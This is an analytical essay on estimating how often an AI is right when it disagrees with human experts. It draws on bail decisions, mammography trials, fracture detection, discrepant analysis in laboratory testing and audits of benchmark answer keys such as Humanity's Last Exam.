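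Differences between judges can help recover some of the missing answers. According to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), two influential studies of bail relied on courts assigning cases to judges almost at random and on some judges releasing more people than others. Researchers can then use the outcomes of people released by lenient judges to estimate what would have happened if stricter judges had released similar defendants they detained.

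An invented example shows how this helps with *q*. A strict judge and a lenient judge each see 1,000 defendants who the program predicts will return to court.

| | Strict judge | Lenient judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 700 | 900 | 200 |
| Released but failed to return | 35 | 61 | 26 |

Since chance decided which judge each defendant saw, the two groups should be alike. The lenient judge's 200 extra releases therefore account for the 26 extra failures, and the program was right about the other 174, or 87%. Of the 300 defendants whom the strict judge detained against the program's prediction, 200 resemble these extra releases. The other 100 resemble defendants whom even the lenient judge detained, so we don't know how they would have behaved. The program was therefore right in at least 174 and at most 274 of its 300 disagreements with the strict judge, or between 58% and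 91%. Without data from the lenient judge, the range would have been 0 to 100%.

The calculation assumes that the lenient judge would release everyone whom the strict judge would release. If the two judges worry about different kinds of defendant, the extra 200 releases mix different groups, and the 87% no longer describes a definite group of people. The method also provides no information about defendants whom no judge would release. For example, people arrested for murder in New Hampshire may be ineligible for release before trial, according to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018).

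Another approach fills in the missing outcomes by assuming that a case would have turned out badly if many decision-makers consistently reject cases like it. This may be reasonable for training a program, but researchers can't use it to measure *q*, because it assumes that the experts were right. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* warns that all methods for filling in such outcomes depend on assumptions that nobody can verify.

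### Checking a random sample

The best remedy is to choose some disagreements at random and check them, whatever anyone decided at the time. Researchers should sample each direction separately, then weight the results by how many disagreements of each kind there were. The only assumption about the unchecked cases is that chance alone separates them from the checked ones. (The judges or tests used for checking can still be wrong, of course.)

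Random checking is harder with patients than with stored photographs, because patients can refuse. A second Stockholm trial, ScreenTrustMRI, came close to doing it. *Forskningsrapport Fredrik Strand 2026* (Strand, 2026), a report to a Swedish breast cancer charity, includes the trial's first results. An AI scored mammograms that radiologists had already called normal, and the researchers invited 3,821 women with very high scores to take part. Of these, 1,315 agreed, and a random draw assigned 663 of them to have an MRI scan, which finds more cancers than a mammogram. Of the 559 women who had the scan, 36 (6.4%) had cancer.

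A high score indicates elevated risk and does not quite contradict a radiologist who sees nothing on the image, so 6.4% is not a value of *q*. But the trial does show that researchers can test people at random after experts have cleared them. Only a third of the invited women agreed to take part, however, and they may have had more reason to worry than the others. Random assignment makes the women assigned to MRI comparable with the other participants, but not with the women who declined.

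### Weighting by the chance of a check

When researchers can't draw a new random sample, they can try to correct for how people chose which cases to check. They do this by letting each checked case represent the unchecked cases that resemble it.

Suppose the AI reports disease in 1,000 patients and the experts do not. Symptoms are present in 200 of them. Doctors test 150 of these 200 and find disease in 60. The other 800 have no symptoms, and doctors test 80 of them and find disease in 4. Among the tested patients, the AI was right in 64 of 230, or 28%. But each tested patient without symptoms represents 10 patients, while each one with symptoms represents 1.33. With this weighting, the AI was right in about 80 of the patients with symptoms and 40 of the others, so *q* for these disagreements is 12%.

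Weighting works only if the records contain everything that affected both the decision to test and the chance of disease. If doctors tested the 80 patients without symptoms because they looked unwell, and nobody wrote that down, 12% is too high. Every kind of case must also have some chance of being checked. Weighting can't correct for the Canary Islands patients whom family doctors kept calling healthy, because the rules never sent such patients to an ophthalmologist.

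### Following everyone up

Researchers can also learn the true answer by following everyone over time, including people who never had a follow-up test. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) describes a study that divided 82,899 women into four groups, according to whether the radiologists and an AI had each found their mammograms suspicious, and followed them for a median of 5.3 years. This method checks cases that only the AI flagged in the same way as cases that only the radiologists flagged, provided that few people drop out.

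It is difficult to choose how long to wait. ScreenTrustMRI allows a comparison between waiting and testing because researchers also followed the women who did not get a scan. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports late detection in 26.1 per 1,000 of these women over 27 months, compared with 4.8 per 1,000 in the MRI group. Late detection meant a cancer that appeared between screenings, was larger than 15 millimeters or had spread to the lymph nodes. The scans had found cancer in 64 of every 1,000 women scanned. The 26.1 figure leaves out small cancers that the next regular screening caught, so it is not directly comparable with the 64. But a researcher who counted only late cancers would probably have recorded many correct AI warnings as false alarms.

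The figures suggest that the AI picked out the right women. Gudmundsson (2026), in *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar*, reports a late-detection rate of just under 3 per 1,000 among women the AI classified as low-risk, although that group was not part of the random draw.

Short follow-up may especially understate the accuracy of an AI that finds slow-growing disease. In the German study, all nine invasive cancers that only the AI detected were of a lower-risk type, whose cells usually divide slowly. If the radiologists had dismissed them, some might not have caused symptoms for years. Longer follow-up would catch more of these cancers but would also include cancers that began after the disputed mammogram. Researchers should therefore fix the follow-up period in advance and, where the original images exist, have someone re-read them, as Pareja-Ríos and colleagues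 did.

### Reporting a range

If none of this is possible, researchers can still report the limits for *q* and say which assumptions would narrow them. For the 1,886 mammograms that only the AI flagged in Stockholm, the limits are 1% and 96% without any assumptions. If the women who were not recalled were no more likely to have cancer than those who were recalled, the upper limit falls to 22%.

Outside information can lower the upper limit again. ScreenTrustMRI reports that around 30% of cancers in screened women appear between screenings. ScreenTrustCAD found 269 cancers at screening, so we would expect about 115 more to appear before the next one. Even if all 115 of those women were among the 1,886, the AI would have been right in only about 7% of these disputes. This limit leaves out cancers that take longer to appear, and the usual 30% may not apply to a trial in which an AI helped to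 find cancers earlier. A reader who doubts the 30% figure can go back to the limit of 22%, and one who also doubts that the radiologists recalled the likelier cases can go back to 96%.

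## How many disagreements to check and what they can prove

Even if every verdict is correct, a measured *q* depends partly on which cases happened to be in the study. If researchers check *n* disagreements, each about a different case, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √[*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*].

Nobody knows *q* in advance, so the safest choice is to assume it is 50%, where the margin of error is widest. Estimating *q* to within 5 points then takes about 384 checked disagreements. If the AI and the expert disagree in 6% of cases, both must answer about 6,400 cases to produce that many.

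| Margin of error | Disagreements to check | Cases needed if *d* is 6% | Cases needed if *d* is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 96 | 1,600 | 480 |
| 5 points | 384 | 6,400 | 1,920 |
| 3 points | 1,067 | 17,800 | 5,300 |
| 2 points | 2,401 | 40,000 | 12,000 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many disagreements. A lopsided result needs fewer, and if *q* is near 90%, about 138 are enough for a 5-point margin. In the table of 1,000 cases at the start, the AI was right in 35 of 60 disagreements, which is 58% with a margin of 12 points.

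The figure of 384 assumes that the judges' verdicts are always correct. If the judges are right 90% of the time, both when the AI is right and when the expert is right, correcting for their mistakes raises the number to 600, even if the researchers know those error rates exactly. A hospital that wants to estimate *q* separately for the AI's alarms and the doctors' alarms needs 384 of each. Researchers who already have thousands of disagreements on file need to check only a random 384 of them.

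### Testing whether the AI wins more than half

Sometimes the question is only whether the AI is right in more than half of its disagreements. For yes-or-no questions, this is the same as asking whether it is more accurate than the expert, and the standard tool is McNemar's test. Write *x* for the disagreements in which the AI was right and *y* for those in which the expert was. If the two are equally accurate, each disagreement is like the toss of a fair coin, so *x* and *y* should differ only by chance. The test statistic is

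(*x* − *y*)²/(*x* + *y*).

Two equally accurate parties would produce a value above 3.84 only about 5% of the time. The value is 1.7 for the 35 and 25 in the first table, and 2.2 for the fracture software, which was right in 81 disputes and wrong in 101. Neither result is good evidence that one side is more accurate, but neither shows that the two are equally accurate.

With few disagreements, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. MedCalc's *McNemar test*, a page in a statistics program's manual, compares a blood test with an ultrasound scan. The two agreed in 66 patients. The blood test alone was positive in 15 others, and the ultrasound alone in 4. A fair coin tossed 19 times would split at least that unevenly about 1.9% of the time.

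That example shows that the blood test gives more positive results, but as MedCalc notes, it doesn't show whether the extra positives are real disease or false alarms. To learn anything about *q*, researchers must sort the disagreements by which side was right, not by which side gave the positive result.

The number of disagreements a study needs depends on how far *q* is from one half. For an 80% chance of a significant result, it needs roughly 780 if the true *q* is 55%, 190 if it is 60%, and 30 if it is 75%. If the true figure were the 58% in the first table, a study would need about 280 disagreements, or 4,700 cases, to show reliably that the AI was more accurate.

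### A worked example from Singapore

*Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* provides enough detail to work through all of this. The study compared 17 radiologists at a Singapore hospital with an AI called FxMammo on mammograms from 500 women, half of whom had cancer. Biopsies had confirmed the cancers. The other women had either a benign biopsy or no cancer diagnosis during two years of follow-up.

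| | 4 consultants | 4 senior residents | 9 junior residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,500 |
| Only the AI reported cancer, and it was right | 157 | 215 | 502 |
| Only the AI reported cancer, and it was wrong | 79 | 82 | 181 |
| Only the radiologist reported cancer, and the AI was right | 17 | 23 | 58 |
| Only the radiologist reported cancer, and the AI was wrong | 66 | 60 | 97 |
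| All disagreements | 319 | 380 | 838 |
| Share in which the AI was right | 55% | 63% | 67% |

The AI was right in 174 of its 319 disagreements with consultants (55%) and in 560 of its 838 with junior residents (67%). The consultant figure combines two very different rates, because whoever reported cancer in this set of cases was usually right. The AI was right in 157 of the 236 cases where only it reported cancer (67%), but in 17 of the 83 where only the consultant did (20%).

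#### Which readings the table describes

The radiologists read every case twice, first alone and then, after a month's break, with the AI's risk scores and heat maps. The table of disagreements is not labelled by session, but its counts show that it covers the second. The AI gave one answer per woman, so its accuracy must be the same whichever group of radiologists it is compared with. Adding each group's accuracy to its accuracy gap with the AI should therefore give the same total. The totals are 83.7%, 80.9% and 82.0% if we use the radiologists' accuracy when reading alone, but 85.2% for all three groups if we use their accuracy with the AI's help.

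The 55%, 63% and 67% therefore describe disagreements that remained after the radiologists had seen the AI's output. The study does not report how many disagreements there were when the radiologists read alone. But if they and the AI shared at least as many errors as chance would produce, the AI was right in at least 56% of those earlier disagreements with consultants and at least 66% of those with junior residents. So the percentages for reading alone were probably not much lower.

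#### Several disagreements about one patient

The 319 disagreements with consultants concern only 145 women. If three consultants contradict the AI about the same woman, the AI is either right all three times or wrong all three times. Counting these as three separate tests makes the result look more certain than it is.

If *m* is the number of disagreements about each woman, the disagreements are worth only about

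(Σ*m*)²/Σ*m*²

independent ones, where Σ means adding up over all the women. This assumes that the AI is right about equally often whether one consultant or several contradicted it. The study does not give *m* for each woman, but with four consultants it must be between 1 and 4. The 319 disagreements are therefore worth between 100 and 140 independent ones, and the margin of error is 8 to 10 points instead of the 5.5 that the simple formula gives. The AI may well have been right in fewer than half of such disagreements. With the junior residents, the margin grows from 3 points to between 6 and 9, which still leaves the AI's 67% clearly above one half.

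Researchers with the full data can get an exact margin by repeatedly drawing random samples of patients, keeping all of each patient's readings together, and measuring how much *q* varies. The FDA guidance assumes one sample per patient and advises anyone with more to consult FDA statisticians. The 384 in a study plan should therefore all be different cases. None of this accounts for the uncertainty from having only four consultants, all from one hospital.

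### Adjusting for how common the disease is

Half of the women in the Singapore study had cancer, compared with about 1 in 200 in the Stockholm screening trial. We can estimate how the same AI and consultants would do in screening by calculating how often each kind of disagreement occurs among women with cancer and among women without it, then combining the two groups in the proportions found in screening.

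The four consultants made 1,000 readings of women with cancer. In 15.7% of them only the AI was right, and in 6.6% only the consultant was. In the 1,000 readings of women without cancer, the figures were 1.7% and 7.9%. If a share *p* of women have cancer, then

*q* = [0.157*p* + 0.017(1 − *p*)]/[0.223*p* + 0.096(1 − *p*)].

When *p* is one half, this gives the study's 55%. For 200,000 readings in a population where 1 woman in 200 has cancer, it gives these numbers:

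| | AI right | Consultant right | Share in which the AI is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI reports cancer | 157 | 15,721 | 1% |
| Only the consultant reports cancer | 3,383 | 66 | 98% |
| All disagreements | 3,540 | 15,787 | 18% |

As in the invented screening example earlier, nearly all the disagreements are now about healthy women, so whoever reports cancer is usually wrong. The 1% matches the minimum for AI-only warnings in Stockholm, although that was a different program. By this formula, the AI would be right in most of its disagreements with consultants only if more than about 41% of the women had cancer. For disagreements with junior residents, the threshold is about 23%.

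The AI could still be useful in screening with a *q* of 18%. It would find 157 cancers that the consultants missed and miss 66 that they found, but it would also raise about 12,300 extra false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to call back a healthy woman.

The 18% is also less certain than the 55%. It depends almost entirely on the 96 disagreements about women without cancer, and the AI was right in 17 of those. A study of this design that collected 384 disagreements would have only about 116 about women without cancer, the kind that matters most in screening. Researchers who plan to adjust a result this way should count the disagreements in the group that will be most common in practice.

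Adjusting also assumes that the women in each group resemble those in screening, which is doubtful here. Of the 250 women with cancer, 248 had mammograms rated suspicious or highly suggestive of cancer, so the study contains hardly any cancers that were not already suspected, which are the ones where an AI could help most. Among the women without cancer, 24 had a finding suspicious enough for a biopsy, probably a larger share than in routine screening. The researchers also set the AI's threshold for reporting cancer by giving equal weight to the share of cancers found and the share of healthy women cleared. A screening program would probably choose a stricter threshold to reduce false alarms.

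### What the disagreements leave open

Checking disagreements gives an estimate of *q* and, through the earlier formula, of the difference in accuracy between the AI and the experts. When *d* is 6%, a 5-point margin of error on *q* becomes a margin of only 0.6 points on that difference. Checking the 6,016 agreements as well would not reduce that margin.

Rechecking disputed results can show how much more accurate one test is than another within a study, although the FDA guidance states that it can show only which test is right more often. In the guidance's own example, described earlier, the new test is right in 8 of the 9 disputes, so it is more accurate by exactly 7 patients in 220, or 3.2 percentage points. The guidance is correct about sensitivity, the share of people with a disease whom a test detects. Rechecking the disputes shows that the new test found four more people with the disease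 than the old one did, but not how many people had it, so the difference in sensitivity can't be calculated.

Disagreements also don't show how accurate the AI or the expert is overall. Suppose they disagree on 384 of 6,400 cases and the AI is right in 230 of those. The AI is then 1.2 percentage points more accurate than the expert, but its accuracy could be anywhere from 3.6%, if every agreement is wrong, to 97.6%, if every agreement is correct.

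The remedy is to check some agreements too. If about 99% of them are correct, a random sample of 380 measures that rate to within 1 percentage point, and therefore the AI's overall accuracy to within about 1 point. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999) work out the margins of error for this design in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*. In their invented example, 3,000 specimens are sorted into four groups by their results on a new test and an older one, and a perfect test checks 200 specimens from each group. These 800 checks measure the new test's sensitivity as precisely as about 1,450 checks on randomly chosen specimens would.

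#### Assuming how accurate one side is

In the heart monitor study described earlier, Musgrove and colleagues avoided checking any agreements by assuming that they already knew how well the old program performed. They call this discordant pair analysis, and it saved 93% of the experts' work. For the share of false alarms that each program correctly rejected, the calculation was:

new program's share = old program's share + (extra false alarms rejected in the disputes)/(all false alarms).

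Only the number of extra rejections came from the disputes. The published result implies that there were about 245 among 1,657 false alarms, or 14.8 percentage points. The old program's share, 72.7%, and the proportion of recordings that were false alarms, 38.5%, came from an earlier study.

Any error in the 72.7% figure for the old program causes an error in the estimate for the new one. If the researchers had started from 81.4%, the figure their later full check found for the old program, the same 307 verdicts would have implied that the new program rejected 96% of false alarms. The full check found 88.9%. Musgrove and colleagues ran simulations in which the assumed proportion of real episodes was wrong, and found that their margins of error became unreliable when real episodes were more common than assumed. They did not test the effect of a wrong figure for the old program.

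#### Why the F1 ranking can remain unknown

Disagreements also can't always show which of two programs has the higher F1 score. F1 is twice the number of correct yes answers, divided by the number of yes answers plus the number of real positives. Correct no answers don't count, so agreements don't cancel out as they do for accuracy.

In the ten-item example from Fernández-Barrios and colleagues, call the program that says yes to the three disputed items A and the other B. Both say yes on three more items and no on the last four. Suppose we also know that four of the ten items are real positives. One is among the disputes, so the other three must be among the agreements, and the result depends on where they are:

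| Where the other three positives are | A's accuracy | B's accuracy | A's F1 | B's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Among the items where both say no | 20% | 30% | 0.20 | 0 |
| Among the items where both say yes | 80% | 90% | 0.80 | 0.86 |

A has the higher F1 in the first row and B in the second.

Fernández-Barrios and colleagues found the same problem with real programs. They compared 3,200 pairs of programs, each on 500 items, in tasks such as predicting diabetes and detecting malicious software. In the data set aside for the main test, knowing the truth about every disagreement still left about 21% of comparisons open, with either program possibly ahead by at least 0.01 in F1. Also knowing the total number of real positives reduced this to about 11%. Checking a few agreements usually settled the choice. On average, checking 55 disagreements and 20 agreements out of 500 items was enough to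 pick a program whose F1 was at most 0.01 below the other's. If both programs label the same number of items positive, no agreements need checking, because the program that is right in more of the disagreements also has the higher F1.

### Discrepant analysis in laboratory testing

Medical researchers have long argued about checking only disagreements. When companies were developing new tests for infections such as chlamydia in the 1980s and 1990s, the usual standard for comparison was growing the bacteria in a culture. A positive culture was almost always correct, but cultures missed some infections. When a new test found one of these, the comparison counted it as a false alarm.

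Laboratories responded by running a third test on the specimens where the first two disagreed. They changed the reference result to match the third test and then scored the new test again. This practice is called discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. *Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test* (Alonzo and Pepe, 1998) dates it to 1984 at the latest and reports that laboratories also used it for tuberculosis, hepatitis C and herpes tests. *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis* (Hadgu, 1996) was the first published objection. It pointed out that the method makes a new test look better than it is, even when the third test is perfect.

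As in the FDA's example, such corrections can only turn disagreements into agreements, so the new test's score can't fall. And because the third test is run only on specimens where the new test and the culture disagreed, it can't find infections that both missed.

Alonzo and Pepe show the effect with data from 324 patients at clinics in China and Taiwan. The test under evaluation detects chlamydia proteins, and the third test, PCR, detects the bacterium's DNA.

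| How the researchers decided who was infected | Infections the new test found | Uninfected patients it cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Culture alone | 20 of 23 (87.0%) | 294 of 301 (97.7%) |
| Culture, changed to match PCR in the 10 disputes | 24 of 26 (92.3%) | 295 of 298 (99.0%) |
| Culture or PCR positive, with PCR on all 301 culture-negative specimens | 24 of 29 (82.8%) | 292 of 295 (99.0%) |

Rechecking the specimens on which the two tests disagreed raised the new test's sensitivity from 87.0% to 92.3%. But PCR testing of the 294 specimens that were negative on both tests found two more infections, and sensitivity fell to 82.8%, below the original figure. If PCR had found nine more infections instead of two, sensitivity would have been 67%.

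If the coin flip mentioned earlier replaced PCR here, about half of the 10 disputes would be decided in the new test's favor, and its sensitivity would rise to about 94%. That is higher than the sensitivity found using PCR, so the improvement after rechecking is not evidence that the new test was right.

#### The case for the method

Defenders of discrepant analysis replied that scoring a new test against culture alone is also biased, because it penalizes the test for detecting infections that culture misses. *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates Computed by Discrepant Analysis* compared the two biases for tests of this kind. Specificity is the share of uninfected people whom the test clears, and the paper found that discrepant analysis introduced little bias into it, generally less than culture alone did. The bias in sensitivity depended on how often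 culture gave false positives.

The table supports this defense for specificity. Rechecking only the disputes gave 99.0%, the same as the fuller check, while culture alone gave 97.7%. A couple of undiscovered infections barely change a specificity calculated from about 300 uninfected patients, but they can greatly change a sensitivity calculated from fewer than 30 infected patients. Hawkins and colleagues take a middle position, that the figures after rechecking are always at least as high as the original ones, but either may be closer to the truth.

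#### The regulator's position and current practice

The FDA convened its advisory panels on the subject in 1998, issued draft guidance in 2003 and published the final version in 2007. In it, the FDA tells companies not to calculate sensitivity, specificity or agreement from results that were changed after rechecking disagreements. Companies may still recheck disagreements, but should report the outcome next to the original, unaltered table. Unbiased estimates require applying a reference standard to at least some of the cases where the results agreed.

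Some studies follow this advice. In *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, the researchers investigated the disputed results but left them out of the performance figures. *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay*, by contrast, reports a third test on only the disputed specimens for four viruses, including influenza and the virus that causes COVID-19. The researchers then evaluated each original test separately, using the majority of the three results as the reference. Where the first two tests agreed, they already formed a majority, so this reference could not show that both were wrong.

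Alonzo and Pepe propose a rule, fixed in advance, that combines several existing tests and ignores the new one, as in the last row of the table. To save money, laboratories can run the extra test on only a random sample of the specimens that were negative on both earlier tests. Such rules can still be wrong, because the tests they combine are imperfect. A later rule for chlamydia and gonorrhea counted a person as infected if any two of four comparison tests were positive, and *Evaluation of screening tests for detecting Chlamydia trachomatis* (2012) found that this rule could also produce highly biased results.

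#### The same problem in AI benchmarks

People who maintain AI benchmarks do something similar when they review only the questions where a model's answer differs from the answer key. Suppose the expert in the original table of 1,000 cases wrote the key, and the AI scores 94% against it. Reviewers examine the 60 disagreements and correct the key in the 35 where the AI was right, which raises its score to 97.5%. The new score is closer than the old one to the AI's true accuracy of 96.5%, but it is still one percentage point too high because the AI keeps credit for the 10 mistakes it shares with the expert.

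The expert's answers now score 96.5% instead of their true 95.5%, so the gap between the AI and the expert is correct. But a comparison with another AI can be wrong. An AI that made no mistakes would score only 99% on the corrected key, because it would lose credit on the 10 questions that nobody reviewed. It would appear 1.5 points better than the first AI, when it is really 3.5 points better. Before using a corrected key to rank other models, the benchmark's maintainers should also review a random sample of questions on which the first model agreed with the key.

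## What existing data show

Few researchers have set out to measure *q*, but some have published enough data for others to calculate it. A usable dataset includes the AI's and the expert's answers to every case, or at least how often each was right when they disagreed. Each must have answered without seeing the other's answer, and the correct answer must come from a third source.

The last condition rules out many studies that meet the others. *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested fracture-detection software for three months in the emergency department of a Taipei hospital. The researchers hid the software's output from the doctors, so the two sides' answers are independent. But the study treats the radiologist's report as the truth, so it counts all 1,357 cases in which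 only the software reported a fracture as the software's mistakes. As illustrations, the researchers picked out 11 of these in which the patient had also had a CT scan, and the scan confirmed a fracture in 7. Nobody checked the other 1,346. Without further assumptions, the software could have been right in anything from 0.5% to 99.7% of these disagreements.

### Children with brittle bones

*External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues, 2025) comes much closer to what is needed. The researchers tested commercial software on 336 X-ray images of 48 children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a genetic condition that makes bones fragile. Seven radiologists marked the fractures they saw without AI help. Two senior children's radiologists, who also had the children's earlier images and the reason for each examination,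 agreed on the reference answers.

The paper counts 86 disagreements in which at least five of the seven radiologists contradicted the AI. The radiologists were right in 76 of them, so *q* was 12%. This rate was about the same whether the AI or the radiologists had reported the fracture.

| Radiologists who contradicted the AI | Disagreements | AI right | Share | Expected share if all errors were independent |
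|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 7 | 30 | 5 | 17% | 5% |
| 6 of 7 | 30 | 5 | 17% | 0.5% |
| All 7 | 26 | 0 | 0% | under 0.1% |

The AI was never right in the 26 cases where all seven radiologists opposed it. With so few cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 11%, and possibly higher because many of the images show the same children.

The last column comes from the panel formula given earlier, using the accuracies the paper reports for individual fractures (65% for the AI and 76% for the average radiologist). The AI did better against five or six radiologists than the formula predicts, which suggests that the radiologists tended to make the same mistakes. In 7 of the 10 disagreements where the AI was right, most of the radiologists had reported a fracture that was not there. Pauling and colleagues suggest that radiologists may report too many fractures in these children because missing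 one seems worse.

The reference standard is probably biased toward the radiologists, because two more radiologists looking at the same image may overlook the same faint fracture. These cases were not checked against CT scans or later outcomes, so the zero in the last row is partly due to how the study determined the correct diagnosis.

The 12% also covers only disagreements with a large majority of the radiologists. The paper does not report how often the AI was right when it disagreed with an individual radiologist, but if the AI's and radiologists' errors were independent, their accuracies imply about 37%.

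### Emergency X-rays

Parpaleix, Parsy and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of a combined musculoskeletal and chest deep learning-based detection solution*, used another version of the same company's software on X-rays from 1,772 patients at a French hospital. An emergency doctor had read each X-ray first and a radiologist had reported on it later, both without AI. According to the abstract, the emergency doctors misdiagnosed 172 patients, and the AI was right in 90% of those cases.

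That 90% is the AI's accuracy on the 172 cases in which the doctors disagreed with the radiologists, and the doctors were wrong in all of them. The AI either gave the right answer (155 cases) or repeated the doctor's mistake (17 cases). This group leaves out the 194 patients for whom the AI was wrong and the doctor was right. The AI and the doctors disagreed about 155 + 194 = 349 patients, and the AI was right about 155 of them, so *q* is 44%, not 90%.

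The paper's error rates also allow us to separate the two directions:

| | AI right | Doctor right | Share in which the AI is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI reports an abnormality | 32 | 157 | 17% |
| Only the doctor reports an abnormality | 123 | 37 | 77% |
| All disagreements | 155 | 194 | 44% |

The AI was 88% accurate and the doctors 90%. With those accuracies and independent errors, *q* would be 44%, exactly what the counts show.

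Even 44% may be too low. A senior radiologist reviewed only the 190 cases in which the emergency doctor and the first radiologist had given different answers. In at least 176 of the AI's 194 losses, the doctor and the radiologist agreed with each other, so nobody looked again. If the AI was right in just 20 of those, *q* would be 50%. The radiologists also had access to the patients' medical records, so the doctor's opinion may have influenced some of their reports. (The paper's first author is a co-founder of the company that makes the software, but these weaknesses work against the AI.)

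### Diabetes codes in hospital records

Hospitals give each patient's diagnoses standard codes, mainly for billing. In *Detecting Miscoded Diabetes Diagnosis Codes in Electronic Health Records for Quality Improvement*, Rashidian, Abell-Hart and colleagues (2020) trained a model to use test results, medications and earlier codes to predict whether a patient's record would contain a diabetes code. They selected 64 cases in which the prediction differed from the record, drawn from two hospitals. At least three physicians reviewed each case without knowing the model's prediction or whether the record contained a diabetes code.

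The physicians sided with the model in 52 of the 64 cases, or 81%, with a margin of error of about 10 points. They did so in 37 of the 39 cases where they were confident of their own verdict, and in 15 of the other 25.

The blinding was good, but the choice of cases favored the model. The researchers sampled only cases where the model put the probability of diabetes above 83% or below 17%. Their estimates of how many patients have the wrong code imply that these confident cases made up only about half of the model's disagreements with the record. If the physicians had agreed with the model in half of the remaining disagreements, its overall *q* would be about 65%.

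The physicians also saw only the data the model had used, which did not include doctors' notes. Whoever assigned the code may have relied on a note that mentioned diabetes when the test results looked normal. The model and the physicians could then make the same mistake, and the study would count it as a success for the model.

A model is also more likely to be right when it disagrees with a billing code than when it disagrees with a doctor who has just considered the question. Some records are wrong because somebody forgot to enter a code or copied an old one. The model learned from these codes, so it probably learned to repeat any mistake that coders make consistently. Its disagreements with the record would then mostly involve irregular slips, which are easier to correct. The 81% is useful to a hospital that wants to find errors in its records, but it is weak evidence of how often the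 model would be right when it disagreed with a diabetes specialist.

### Fact-checking the news

*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) tests how well chatbots answer questions about politics and current events. Experts with fact-checking experience judged whether claims in the chatbots' answers were true, and an AI judge built from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 did the same. A senior fact-checker then reviewed more than 200 claims that the AI had called false and the experts had called true, and found that in 60% of them the AI was either right or had found a real ambiguity. The experts had accepted, for example, a claim that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile program had expired, when some remained.

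The paper does not report how many of the 60% were clear errors and how many were ambiguous. The experts had instructions to call a claim false only if the evidence clearly contradicted it, and to call ambiguous claims true. Under those instructions, the experts were right about every ambiguous claim and the AI was wrong. The AI's *q* in these disputes is therefore at most 60%, and could be much lower.

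The experts often disagreed with each other about the claims. Their agreement on the test set was 0.39, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They mostly differed over how strictly to apply the standard, such as whether the evidence supported a claim that "most states" openly criticize the structure of the UN Security Council. Under Härtel's classification, these disputes would count as ambiguous questions and be set aside.

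Wilde and colleagues also report that about 85% of all the AI's "false" verdicts were correct or defensible. That figure includes verdicts the experts had agreed with, so it does not measure how often the AI was right when it disagreed with them. The review also did not cover claims that the AI accepted and the experts rejected.

### Peer review of scientific papers

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. About 26% of the AI's criticisms had no counterpart in any human review of the same paper. The scientists judged 82% of these correct, compared with 84% of the AI criticisms that a human reviewer had also made.

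A reviewer who doesn't mention a flaw has not denied that it exists, so the 82% is not a *q*. Human reviewers often overlook or leave out points that their colleagues raise. On average, one human reviewer made only about 26% of the criticisms that another made of the same paper. Counting silence as disagreement would therefore mean that human reviewers disagree with one another about most of their criticisms.

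The ratings are also somewhat uncertain. When two scientists independently rated the same 908 criticisms, they disagreed about the correctness of 14%, which is not far below the share of AI criticisms that the study classified as incorrect. A correct criticism can also be insignificant or poorly supported. Of the AI criticisms that no human had made, the scientists judged only 48% to be correct, significant and well supported.

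A researcher could adapt this design to measure *q* by asking human reviewers directly about each point the AI raised, such as whether the sample is large enough to support the conclusion, without telling them that the AI had objected. Other scientists would then judge the points on which the human reviewer and the AI disagreed.

### Answer keys of hard tests

The sources so far mostly test specialized software or outdated models. Audits of expert-written answer keys include newer general-purpose models.

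The answer keys of hard tests contain many errors. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports an audit of Humanity's Last Exam by the research company FutureHouse. The audit found that published literature contradicted about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers or showed them to be misleading. The test's makers later put the error rate at 18%. According to The Decoder, the experts who reviewed the questions spent only a few minutes on each and did not have to check the answer fully. Test makers who keep the questions that models get wrong, in order to make a test hard, also tend to keep questions with wrong answer keys.

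#### Physics questions

In the physics audit by Ansari and colleagues, GPT-5.6-Sol had 94 real disagreements with the key of Humanity's Last Exam, and the question or the key was defective in 86 of them. Its *q* was therefore at most 91%. The model was clearly right in some of these cases. In a question about the apparent angles between stars, for example, the key's author had the correct algebra but wrote −√2 instead of 2 − √2 in the last step.

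The auditors saw the model's answer and a preliminary review written by an AI before they gave a verdict, which may have inclined them toward the model. They also found the task difficult. On the four benchmarks audited this way, two reviewers gave different verdicts on 56 of the 196 questions they both reviewed (29%), and a third reviewer settled those cases.

Another audit suggests that the true *q* was well below 91%. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from the same test, which found 16 with an incorrect or physically impossible key. At that rate, about 33 of the 202 questions that Ansari and colleagues used would have a wrong key. Even if the model contradicted all 33 keys and was right each time, those cases would make up about a third of its disagreements. Most of the other defective questions would then have missing information or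 several defensible answers, and should not count for either side. The comparison is rough because the two audits may have applied different standards and the 99 questions were what remained after some filtering.

#### The whole of Humanity's Last Exam

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to check all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Experts accepted 668 as they were, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The researchers then scored models on the text-only questions before and after the revisions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 33% right on the original version and 43% on the revised one. On the questions whose wording or answer had changed, its score rose from 14% to 52%.

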